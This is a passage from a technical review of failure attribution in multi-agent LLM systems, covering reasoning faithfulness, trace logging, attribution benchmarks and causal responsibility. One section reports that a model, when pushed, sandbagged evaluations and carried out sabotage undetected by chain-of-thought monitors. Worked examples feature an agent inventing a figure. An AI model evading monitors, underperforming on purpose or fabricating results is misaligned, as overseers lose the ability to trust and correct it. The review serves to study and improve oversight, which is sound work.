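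*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on the combination of model, task and form of reasoning. When a team's agents use different models, a good faithfulness result for one agent is therefore weak evidence about the others.

An investigator can test stated reasoning by changing it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments that insert a mistake into the reasoning or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes another test, which changes the factor the model named as decisive. For example, a procurement agent might write that it placed a rush order because the forecast was high. If it still places a rush order when a replay gives it a low forecast, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

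Monitorability, a related property, is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out an important factor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released on 3 September, reports that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

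OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that the model concealed messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The tests don't show that Astra's reasoning misleads engineers after an ordinary mistake. They matter more when an investigator suspects deliberate evasion, because innocent-looking reasoning is then weak evidence against it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

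Future models' reasoning may be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of the looped Transformer architecture. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Tool calls and their results would still be available as evidence, because the surrounding software can record them separately from what the model writes about them.

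### Storage, privacy and reading time

Recording every input in full takes up space because an agent usually sends its history to the model again at every step. If each step adds one page, the inputs for a 66-step run come to 1 + 2 + … + 66 = 2,211 pages, of which only 66 are distinct. Software can save each page once and reconstruct the inputs later, but it must also record every cut or summary it made to the history. Otherwise the reconstruction may include a warning that was never sent to the model.

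Recording need not slow a system down much. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records model calls, tool calls and decisions about which step comes next. The tool added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage per recorded event. In a separate test with a small model on a laptop, any delay was too small to detect. The storage figure comes from agents that took only three steps, so it is a poor guide to long runs. Monitoring a run as it happens takes additional compute, and OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of Astra's tool use when outside customers use it.

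Privacy is harder to manage because a full input can include anything a user typed or a tool retrieved. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by using public tasks and a browser without personal profiles or cookies. They also removed file paths and possible personal identifiers, then inspected every released trace by hand. A company that records its customers' work cannot use only public tasks.

Chawla and Koul remove secrets before saving a record, but doing so can destroy evidence. In the failed login that Cemri and colleagues described, the username had the wrong format. A trace that replaced every username with asterisks would hide the mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing some sensitive text with a hash, a short code computed from the text. Matching hashes would show that a message arrived unaltered, but an investigator couldn't tell from them whether its content was wrong.

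Someone then has to read the trace, which can be long. The failed single-agent runs that Canale and Soulis used averaged 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens, and the longest had nearly 58,000 tokens. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that engineers rarely read raw logs from beginning to end. They use software that arranges the record by component, action and dependency so they can go straight to the relevant part. The paper gives language models a similar map of the run, lets them request the underlying log, and finds that the way a trace is organized affects how well they diagnose the failure.

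### Standards and debuggers

A shared format lets engineers examine traces from different systems with the same software, but it doesn't guarantee that the traces contain enough information to explain a failure. OpenTelemetry's draft standard makes recording message text optional, which is understandable given the privacy risks, so developers who need the text have to choose to record it.

Most existing tools are better at displaying a run than at testing an explanation of it. Chawla and Koul cite OpenInference and Phoenix, both from Arize AI, as examples of tracing tools that record what happened. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves checkpoints so that developers can resume a run from an earlier point. Shah's tool produces an interactive report on a failed run that shows, for each step, how often the outcome would be good or bad if the agent made that decision again. He has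 checked the method on artificial examples with known causes, which is a necessary first test but much easier than diagnosing a real team of agents.

Chronicle lets a developer keep part of a recorded run fixed and execute the rest with new code. In one example, a user wants to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent orders 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chronicle supplies the model's recorded decision and runs the ordering tool again with a new limit on trade size, so the developer can see whether the limit would have blocked that order. A conventional test that also replays the tool's recorded result would always show the bad trade, because the new code would never run.

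Chronicle gave the expected result for all six incidents in its benchmark, but Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the fixes and the tests together and used simulated models. None of the incidents involved messages passing between several agents. Chronicle also can't yet capture parallel tool calls, and it can miss a change in the order of events if each type of event still occurs the same number of times.

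## How the responsible agent and step are found

Failure attribution means using the trace of a failed run to identify the one agent and one step responsible. People can do this by reading the trace, but a single failure often takes a developer several minutes to tens of minutes, according to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026). Since 2025, researchers have therefore tried to automate the search with language models.

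### The decisive error

The target of the search is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, write this in symbols, following an earlier benchmark called Who&When. Let τ be a run, and let Ω(τ) be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. R(τ, t, a′) is a new run that keeps everything before step t, replaces the action at step t with a correct action a′, and continues from there. In simplified form:

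step t is decisive if Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1
responsible step t* = the smallest decisive t
responsible agent i* = the agent that acted at step t*

In one of their examples, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in a company's data for the first quarter of 2024, and it wrongly answered "North". At step 2, the web-browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date. At step 6, the coding agent's program produced an error. The wrong date became apparent only at step 11. Fixing the program would not have helped, because it would still have analysed the wrong file. Fetching the right file at step 2 would have made the run succeed. Going back for the right file at step 11 might have worked too, so that step could also be decisive, but step 2 is responsible because it came first.

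The correct action a′ is an idealization. If it could contain anything, the plan at step 1 could include the final answer, and step 1 would be decisive in every run. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit a′ to a small repair that does not reveal the solution. Applying this limit still requires judgement, and careful readers of the same log sometimes choose different steps, so no method will match the labels every time.

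### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, each labeled with the responsible agent and step. Of these failures, 58 come from Magentic-One, which has a fixed team, and 126 come from teams that Captain-Agent assembled for each task. The two parts are called "hand-crafted" and "algorithm-generated" after how the teams were designed, and the failures in both occurred naturally. The tasks are questions for a general assistant, and many require searching the web or reading files.

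The Captain-Agent logs average about nine steps. The Magentic-One logs range from 5 to 130 steps, and 20 of the 58 have at least 59, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

Experts chose the labels by reading the logs and discussing them until they agreed. They did not correct the supposed mistakes and rerun the systems, so each label is a judgement that a correction would have prevented the failure. The logs also lack the agents' inputs, and Chen and colleagues showed with fuller traces that this makes attribution harder.

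### Three ways to read a log

The Who&When study tested three procedures that all use an ordinary language model but differ in how much of the log they give the model at a time.

In the all-at-once procedure, the model receives the task and the whole log and names an agent and a step in a single answer. The important evidence may be hard to notice in a long log, and a program error is easier to notice than a wrong date on a file. When Zhang and colleagues gave the sales example to the small model Qwen3-8B, it attributed the failure to the coding agent's error at step 6.

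In the step-by-step procedure, the model reads the first step and classifies whether it contains the responsible error. If it answers no, it reads the next step as well, and so on until it answers yes. It therefore has to assess the file at step 2 without the evidence from step 11.

False alarms also accumulate. Suppose the responsible error is at step 30 and the model wrongly objects to 5 per cent of harmless steps. Its chance of passing the first 29 steps without a false alarm is

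0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.23

Even if the model always recognized the real error on reaching it, it would find that error in fewer than a quarter of such runs. To reach step 30 without a false alarm in nine runs out of ten, its false-alarm rate could be at most about 0.36 per cent per step. A more lenient model would raise fewer false alarms, but it might miss the real mistake and name one of its consequences instead.

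Binary search needs fewer decisions. The model decides which half of the log contains the responsible error, the software discards the other half, and the process repeats until one step is left. A 64-step log takes six decisions. If each is right 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six are right is

0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18

For a 90 per cent chance of success, each decision would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time. The procedure cannot recover from a wrong choice because it never returns to the discarded half. The first choice may also be the hardest, since the mistake is often in one half of the log and its visible consequences in the other.

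### Results against guessing

In the Who&When study, the best average accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the responsible step. On the longest logs, accuracy for the step was near zero. The study is from 2025 and used older models.

Liao and colleagues list the following scores for the three procedures when the model did not have the correct answer to the task:

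| Procedure | Magentic-One logs: right agent (%) | Magentic-One logs: right step (%) | Captain-Agent logs: right agent (%) | Captain-Agent logs: right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |

Of the three methods, reading everything at once is clearly the best for finding the responsible agent, but none is much use for finding the step. On the Magentic-One logs, the scores of 5.2 and 6.9 per cent mean three and four correct answers out of 58, while guessing would give two or three.

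*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that random guesses succeed 11.9 per cent of the time on the 126 Captain-Agent logs. By that figure, all three procedures do slightly better than chance. They appear to do worse than chance when compared with the higher estimate of the guessing rate, but 11.9 per cent seems more plausible for logs that average nine steps.

Agent-level accuracy is higher than step-level accuracy partly because a run has fewer agents than steps. If the responsible agent acts twenty times, a method that picks any of those twenty steps gets the agent right, even if it picks the wrong step.

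### One failure or many

The Who&When study found that these methods were better at ranking agents over many failures than at explaining a single one. To see why, suppose that agents A, B and C caused 50, 30 and 20 of a hundred failures, and that a method identifies the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and divides its mistakes equally between the other two. On average, it would attribute about 38 failures to A, 32 to B and 29 to C. The order is correct, though the gaps are smaller and nearly half of the individual answers are wrong.

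This works only if the method's mistakes are not biased towards one agent. If B is a coding agent whose errors are easy to spot, the method might choose B every time it misattributes a failure caused by A or C. It would then attribute about 49 failures to B and 34 to A, so an engineer would start by improving the wrong agent.

### Training on manufactured failures

Labelled failures are scarce because experts have to read each one, so Zhang and colleagues had software produce them. For a failed run, a language model given the correct solution proposes a small repair to the first step, and the software reruns the rest of the task. If the task still fails, the model repairs the next step instead, and so on until a run succeeds. The step whose repair led to success is labelled as the responsible one. For a successful run, the software corrupts one action and continues from there. If the task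 then fails, the corrupted step gets the label. The resulting collection, TracerTraj, has more than 2,000 failures in programming, mathematics and general tasks.

These labels are not certain, because each depends on a single rerun. Luan and colleagues found that many successful tasks fail when repeated, even when no error is inserted. A task can therefore fail after a corrupted step for an unrelated reason, or succeed after an irrelevant repair.

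Zhang and colleagues used the collection to train AgenTracer-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a higher reward for a better answer. If t̂ is the step it names,

reward = ½ × exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2) + ½ × (1 if the agent is right, otherwise 0)

The exponential term is 1 for the right step, 0.61 for a neighbouring step and 0.14 for a step two away. An answer in the wrong format scores zero. The partial credit helps the model learn from answers close to the right step, which are wrong under Who&When's scoring.

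AgenTracer-8B and Claude Sonnet 4 were similarly accurate at finding the responsible step, although the paper claims that AgenTracer-8B consistently surpasses much larger commercial models. Without the correct answer, AgenTracer-8B found the step in 20.7 per cent of the Magentic-One logs and Claude in 19.0 per cent, or 12 logs against 11. On the Captain-Agent logs, Claude was slightly ahead, by 38.8 to 37.3 per cent. A model that matches Claude with only 8 billion parameters is still useful, because a company could run it on its own hardware and keep its traces private.

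GraphTracer also trains a model for the task. It adds a graph showing which earlier outputs each agent used, so the search can trace how information passed between agents instead of following the order of the log.

ASCon, from August 2026, is far smaller, with fewer than 10 million parameters. It converts the text of each step into a list of numbers and combines these with the numbers for the steps before and after. It treats the two directions separately because earlier steps help show whether an action was wrong, while later ones show its effects. It then summarizes each agent from its role and steps, and uses the summary to reassess the steps, since an action that suits a coder may be wrong for a reviewer. It outputs a probability of fault for every agent and every step.

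ASCon identified the right agent 81.0 per cent of the time and the right step 63.3 per cent of the time on test runs from TracerTraj, which also supplied its training data. On Who&When, without further training, it identified the right agent 45.7 per cent of the time and the right step 20.1 per cent of the time.

Some of that drop is normal when a small model is tested on unfamiliar systems, but inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures. Each began as a successful run, into which software inserted a single error that made it fail (*ReCast*, 2026). A classifier that saw only one step at a time found the inserted error in 95 to 100 per cent of runs from two agent systems. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8 per cent of runs from one of them.

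A classifier that identifies an error from a single step does not trace the failure to its source. The audit found that such a classifier beat GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors in the AFTraj benchmark but lost to it on the natural ones. TracerTraj also contains inserted errors, so part of ASCon's 63.3 per cent may come from clues within single steps.

ASCon was more useful as an assistant to a larger model. Jiang and colleagues added its probabilities to the input of several other methods, or used them to narrow the search, and tested each combination on all 184 Who&When logs:

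| Method | Right agent, alone (%) | Right agent, with ASCon (%) | Right step, alone (%) | Right step, with ASCon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7 | 67.4 | 22.3 | 43.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 53.8 | 60.9 | 22.8 | 36.4 |
| SDBL | 57.1 | 57.1 | 31.0 | 34.2 |
| AgenTracer | 50.0 | 55.4 | 26.6 | 30.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and ASCon each find about a fifth of the responsible steps on their own, but together they find more than two-fifths. This is probably because ASCon often ranks the right step near the top but not first, so the larger model can choose from a short list. Combining the larger model with SDBL gave a much smaller gain. SDBL already narrows the log to a suspicious range before it looks for the step.

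### Following an error through the run

Other methods use an existing language model without further training and change how it examines the log. ECHO presents the log at several levels of detail, has several model-based analysts judge it, and combines their answers by consensus. The analysts may still make the same mistakes, as can happen in any vote among similar agents.

FAMAS reruns the failed task many times. It adapts spectrum analysis, a technique for debugging conventional software that looks for parts of a program that are active more often in failed tests than in successful ones. Suppose 12 of 20 reruns fail, and a particular web search occurs in 11 of the failures but in only one of the 8 successes. The search is more likely to be the cause than a planning step that occurs in all 20. Sorting the runs into successes and failures requires the correct answer to the task.

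Error-propagation modelling, or EMFA, which Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to separate the source of an error from its consequences. It has five stages:

1. A language model works out from the user's request what a successful result would require. It then finds the step where the failure becomes visible, which is usually the final answer.
2. The model divides the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier ones.
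3. Starting from the visible failure, the software goes back through these links to collect the relevant steps. The model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error appears, spreads, changes or disappears. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress.
4. The model selects up to two suspects from the spreading errors and up to two from the loops.
5. For each suspect, the model judges whether a small repair would have led to success. If several repairs would, it applies fixed rules about responsibility, such as how to divide blame between an agent that wrote a plan and one that carried it out.

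In the sales example, the path back from "North" would lead through the coding agent's result to the file from step 2. If the coding agent had fixed its program after the error at step 6, EMFA would mark that error as corrected and rule it out as the cause of the failure.

In its last stage, EMFA uses a model to reason through a hypothetical repair without rerunning the system, much as the human experts did when they labelled Who&When. This takes less computation than replay, but a high score shows only agreement with the experts' judgement, not that the repair would have worked.

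Liao and colleagues tested what each search contributes. Without the loop search, step-level accuracy fell from 50.0 to 33.3 per cent on the Captain-Agent logs but barely changed on the Magentic-One logs. Many failures in the shorter Captain-Agent logs therefore seem to involve agents that got stuck. Without the search for spreading errors, step-level accuracy fell to 13.5 per cent on the Captain-Agent logs and 1.7 per cent on the Magentic-One logs.

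### The scores compared

| Method | Correct answer supplied | Magentic-One logs: right agent (%) | Magentic-One logs: right step (%) | Captain-Agent logs: right agent (%) | Captain-Agent logs: right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Yes | 69.1 | 20.7 | 69.6 | 42.9 |
| AgenTracer | No | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| ECHO | No | 67.9 | 26.8 | 67.2 | 27.2 |
| SDBL | No | 68.5 | 27.8 | 63.5 | 39.7 |
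| GraphTracer | No | 69.7 | 28.0 | 67.4 | 44.4 |
| FALAT | No | 73.0 | 29.1 | 59.7 | 38.0 |
| CHIEF | No | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | No | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The AgenTracer figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The rest come from Liao and colleagues, who left out FAMAS because it needs the correct answer. Like EMFA, CHIEF and FALAT search a structured version of the log. ASCon also works without the correct answer, but it is not in the table because its scores, 45.7 per cent for the agent and 20.1 per cent for the step, cover both parts together.

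These methods find the responsible step far more often than the three original procedures do, but their ranking is uncertain. On the 58 Magentic-One logs, EMFA found the correct step in 19 and CHIEF in 17. The 95 per cent confidence interval for EMFA's score runs from about 22 to 46 per cent, which includes every other step-level score for those logs except AgenTracer's.

The methods also use different underlying models, and some of the scores come from the methods' own developers. When Jiang and colleagues ran AgenTracer, it found the right agent in 50.0 per cent of all 184 logs and the right step in 26.6 per cent. Its developers' figures for runs in which it was not given the correct answer average 63.8 and 32.1 per cent. Averaged the same way, EMFA finds the right step in 44.6 per cent of all logs, only slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's help.

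Giving AgenTracer the correct answer raised its accuracy in three of the four columns, but Zhang and colleagues found that the answer lowered some other models' scores. Qwen3-Coder, for instance, found the right step in 13.8 per cent of the Magentic-One logs without the answer and 8.6 per cent with it.

Long logs remain harder. Liao and colleagues divided the Magentic-One logs into six groups by length and found that EMFA's accuracy in identifying the step held up fairly well in the longer groups, while its accuracy in identifying the agent declined in some of them. Each group has only 9 to 11 logs, so one answer changes a score by about ten points. A lower score on long logs can still be a larger improvement over random guessing. EMFA finds the step about eight times as often as a random guess would on the Magentic-One logs and, using the lower estimate for guessing, about four times as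 often on the shorter logs.

### Accuracy in late 2026

Newer models do about as well with a simple prompt as EMFA does with GPT-4o. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Model | Magentic-One logs: right agent (%) | Magentic-One logs: right step (%) | Captain-Agent logs: right agent (%) | Captain-Agent logs: right step (%) |
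|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1 | 25.0 | 61.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.9 | 28.6 | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

The percentages are based on 28 Magentic-One logs and 63 Captain-Agent logs, which together make up about half of the benchmark. The two Opus models differ by one log in identifying the responsible step in the Magentic-One logs.

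Zheng and colleagues also tested seven small open models, which found the right step in 0 to 11 per cent of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 25 to 39 per cent for the newer models. They call the newer models' advantage modest, which understates it. The small models' scores here are identical to those the paper reports for the step-by-step procedure, so the newer models probably used that procedure too. If so, they must raise far fewer false alarms than the models of 2025.

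Zhao and colleagues got similar results with the all-at-once procedure on the 126 Captain-Agent logs. GPT-5.5 found the right step in 45.2 per cent of them. In repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found it in between 45.2 and 50.0 per cent.

The best methods find the right step in about half of the short logs and a third or slightly more of the Magentic-One logs. They identify the right agent in about two-thirds of the short logs and up to four-fifths of the Magentic-One logs. Who&When has been public since 2025, so the newer models' training data may include some of its labels, which would make these figures too high.

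It is unclear whether combining a stronger model with a more elaborate method would give better results. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in EMFA with a newer model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 or GLM-4.7), step-level accuracy on the Captain-Agent logs fell from 50 to about 40 per cent. This may be because EMFA's prompts and rules suit GPT-4o. Liao and colleagues did not test EMFA with the strongest models of 2026.

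Zheng and colleagues suggest that small models' internal activity contains more information about failures than their answers do. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity at each step to score how likely that step is to be the responsible one. With Qwen 7B, the best of three prompting procedures found 14.3 per cent of the responsible steps in the Captain-Agent logs, while the probe found 47.6 per cent. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

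The name is too strong, because the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was given none. The probe may have learned what the experts' chosen steps tend to look like, as the classifier in the audit learned to recognize inserted errors. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers identified parts of the model that attend to the responsible step, then used the step those parts selected to adjust the parts that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2 per cent. The adjustment also relied on labelled examples to find the right parts, and it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model lack.

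### What attribution costs

The amount of text a model reads depends on the procedure. For a 64-step log, the model reads 64 steps in the all-at-once procedure. In binary search, it reads 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 126 steps if it reads the whole remaining section each time. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads up to 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 steps, because it rereads the earlier steps before each decision.

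EMFA makes a series of model calls, while the all-at-once procedure makes one. Liao and colleagues name this extra computation as EMFA's main drawback. FAMAS needs many complete runs of the task for each diagnosis, so the resources it requires depend on how much each run of the original system uses.

Trained methods need most of their computation before they are used. To label one 30-step failure, AgenTracer's software may have to propose 30 repairs and run up to 435 further steps. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model processes each new log once. ASCon needs even less computation, and Jiang and colleagues ran it on an ordinary desktop graphics card.

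Diagnosis also takes an engineer's time, which the accuracy scores don't measure. If a method finds the right step in 36 per cent of long logs, an engineer checking its answer will look in the wrong place almost two times out of three, and will then have to read more of the log. A short list of likely steps may be more practical than a single answer. Zhao and colleagues tested a simple ranking program that uses features of the execution record and no language model. It placed the responsible step in its top three 9.8 percentage points more often than a ranking based only on position in the log.

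## Whether a failure has a single cause

Attribution benchmarks assume that a failed run has one responsible agent and one responsible step. But people who agree on every fact of a run may still hold different agents responsible, depending on their rule for assigning blame. Suppose a user asks a team of agents for a company's annual revenue. A researcher agent can't find the figure and invents one. A verifier agent approves the invented figure, and the orchestrator submits it as the answer.

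### Rival rules for one failed run

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When, assigns responsibility to the earliest decisive error. In this case that error is the researcher's, because the other two agents would have passed on a correct figure too.

Chen and colleagues use a different rule in TraceElephant. An early mistake is not decisive while a later agent still has the job of catching it. In their example, they hold a verifier responsible for missing a made-up fact, because the run could still be saved until the verifier missed it.

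The formal version of their rule selects the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, it would select a step by the orchestrator, which could still have asked for a source before submitting the figure. Chen and colleagues avoid that result by considering each agent's role, and the orchestrator's role did not include checking. An annotator therefore needs to know the agents' instructions as well as their actions.

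*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes another test, which looks for a step that received valid inputs but produced an incorrect output. This test would trace the failure to the researcher, since the verifier's input was already false. Used alone, it would hardly ever attribute a failure to a verifier that missed an error, because a verifier can miss an error only if its input contains one.

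The written guideline for Who&When annotators also differs from the benchmark's formal definition. If several agents made mistakes, annotators following the guideline choose the agent that made the most serious one, even if it was not the earliest. The guideline allows "some subjectivity" in this choice. For example, if one agent invents a number and a verifier fails to check it, one annotator might consider the invention more serious, while another might blame the verifier because checking was its only job.

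An engineer might blame the workflow's design rather than any of the agents. Suppose the verifier was instructed to check that answers were complete and plausible, but no step in the workflow required a source. The verifier then followed its instructions, and the most useful repair is to add a source check. Chen and colleagues report that many failures in their replays came from "systemic design issues", but a TraceElephant label still has to specify a component and a step. Who&When annotators had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

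How the workflow presents a claim can also affect whether an agent questions it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which models were given identical wrong claims in mathematics and logic. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when they appeared to come from the model's own reasoning. If the verifier in the example shares a conversation history with the researcher, that may partly explain its failure.

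### What happens after the correction

The test for a decisive error requires an assumption about what the later agents do once the mistake is corrected. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", while Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run "unfold accordingly". The difference matters most when a run contains more than one serious mistake.

Suppose the orchestrator also reports the revenue in dollars when the company's accounts are in euros. Either mistake alone would make the answer wrong. If correcting one mistake makes every later action correct, then correcting the researcher's invented figure also removes the currency mistake, and the run succeeds. Correcting only the orchestrator's mistake leaves the invented figure in place, so the researcher is solely responsible.

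Under this assumption, the first mistake in a run is decisive whenever the task was still solvable at that point, so in those cases the test adds nothing to a search for the first mistake.

The result changes if the later agents continue as before. Correcting only the researcher's error produces a true figure in the wrong currency, while correcting only the orchestrator's fixes the currency but leaves the figure invented. Neither correction makes the run succeed, so the run has no decisive error and, by the definition, no responsible agent. Philosophers call an outcome with more than one sufficient cause overdetermined. An annotator who must still name one agent has to use a criterion that the definition doesn't provide.

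Trying more corrections could also increase the number of steps found responsible purely by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several corrections leads to success. If an irrelevant change is followed by success 10 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 41 per cent with five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65 per cent with ten.

An investigator also has to decide what to correct. If the researcher saved the invented figure in a shared file, correcting only its message to the verifier leaves the file wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the effect of what an agent sees from the total effect of an error, which includes any changes the error caused in the environment. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to restart from before the error or correct both the message and the file.

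Even an exact copy of the saved environment may not continue like the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states with tools that failed at random, using a fixed sequence of actions and no language model. Five copies of each state always behaved like each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference.

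These tests show that agreement between copies is weak evidence that a replay matches the original. They don't establish that such differences would change a diagnosis, because the final result was the same in every test.

### A change in the chance of failure

Runs vary, so correcting a mistake may make success more likely without guaranteeing it. The effect of a mistake is how much correcting it lowers the chance of failure, which Canale and Soulis estimate with their placebo runs.

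In the example without the currency mistake, suppose the researcher invents a figure 20 per cent of the time. The verifier misses 30 per cent of invented figures, and the orchestrator submits whatever the verifier passes. If the verifier catches an invented figure, the team finds the true one and succeeds.

Shah measures something slightly different. He has the same agent make its decision again, lets all later steps run afresh, and compares the chance of failure with the recorded run, which certainly failed. The two comparisons give different results:

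| Step | Chance of failure if the team repeats this step and all later ones (%) | Fall from the recorded failure (points) | Effect of correcting the mistake (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator plans the task | 6 | 94 | No mistake |
| Researcher supplies the figure | 6 | 94 | 30 |
| Verifier passes the figure | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Orchestrator submits the answer | 100 | 0 | No mistake |

The researcher's step matters more in Shah's comparison, but the verifier's matters more in the other comparison. Correcting the researcher changes the result by only 30 points because the verifier would usually have caught the invented figure.

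Repeating the harmless planning step also gives the researcher another chance, so the planning step appears as important as the researcher's step. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still clearly reduces the chance of failure, which in this example is the verifier's step.

He also offers a way to divide responsibility, using the Shapley value from game theory. It averages how much each action adds to the chance of failure over every order in which the investigator could fix the recorded actions in place. With neither mistake fixed, the chance of failure is 6 per cent. It is 30 per cent with only the researcher's mistake fixed, 20 per cent with only the verifier's, and 100 per cent with both:

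researcher's share = ½ × [(30 − 6) + (100 − 20)] = 52 points
verifier's share = ½ × [(20 − 6) + (100 − 30)] = 42 points

Shah tested this method on an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave the two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 each.

However, repeating a decision with the same agent can hide a consistent fault. If the researcher always invented a figure, rerunning its step would change nothing, and its share of the responsibility would fall to zero. The verifier would get all the remaining responsibility, although the researcher is plainly defective. Shah's tool can also impose a particular action or substitute another model, and either would test this kind of fault better.

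### Degrees of responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed their theory of actual causation for cases in which a simple test of what would have happened otherwise gives the wrong answer. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies a later version of the theory to teams of AI agents and robots. A set of events is an actual cause if changing those events would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts kept as they were, and if the set contains no unnecessary events.

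Holding facts fixed helps an investigator identify causes when a team has a backup. Suppose one researcher agent invented a figure, and a second would have invented the same figure if the first had reported finding nothing. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that the second researcher did not act in the actual run, the false answer depends on the first, which therefore counts as a cause. Without that fact held fixed, the first researcher appears to have made no difference, because the team would have submitted a false figure either way.

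In the run with the currency mistake, neither mistake is a complete cause by itself under this version of the theory, but the two form a cause together. Hana Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility turns this into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. The outcome depends on the invented figure only after someone corrects the currency, so k is 1 and the researcher's degree is 1/2. The orchestrator's degree is also 1/2, by the same reasoning.

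In the original example, correcting either the researcher or the verifier would have prevented the failure without any other change, so k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1 for both. Du and Chen point out that these degrees are not shares of responsibility and need not add up to 1.

The measure also works for votes. Suppose five verifiers decide by majority vote, and all five pass a false figure. Two of them would have to change their votes before any other single vote could change the outcome, so each verifier's degree is 1/3. If the figure passes by three votes to two, each of the three who passed it has a degree of 1.

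A degree of responsibility is different from fault. The orchestrator in the original example is also a cause, because it could have prevented the outcome by refusing to submit the figure. Du and Chen add a label for an agent that faithfully passes on what it received, and they check separately whether each agent broke a duty. They can count a missing action as a cause only if someone was required to take it. They would therefore leave out a source check that the designers never required, as the benchmark labels do.

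Du and Chen also tested cases based on public records of robot accidents. When an accident was nobody's fault, language-model judges always named someone, while Du and Chen's method named nobody. They built both the method and the benchmark, so the method's accuracy needs independent testing. But the test does show a basic problem with asking for one culprit, because this assumes somebody was at fault.

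### Diagnoses with several culprits

Long before language-model agents existed, computer scientists developed diagnostic methods that allow for several faulty parts. In consistency-based diagnosis, which Raymond Reiter formalized in 1987, an investigator describes how each part of a system behaves when it works properly. If the description conflicts with what happened, at least one part must be faulty. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts that, if faulty, would remove the conflict.

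For the revenue example, the rules might be:

- A working researcher supplies only figures that have a source.
- A working verifier passes only figures that have a source.
- A working orchestrator submits the researcher's figure unchanged, and only after the verifier passes it.

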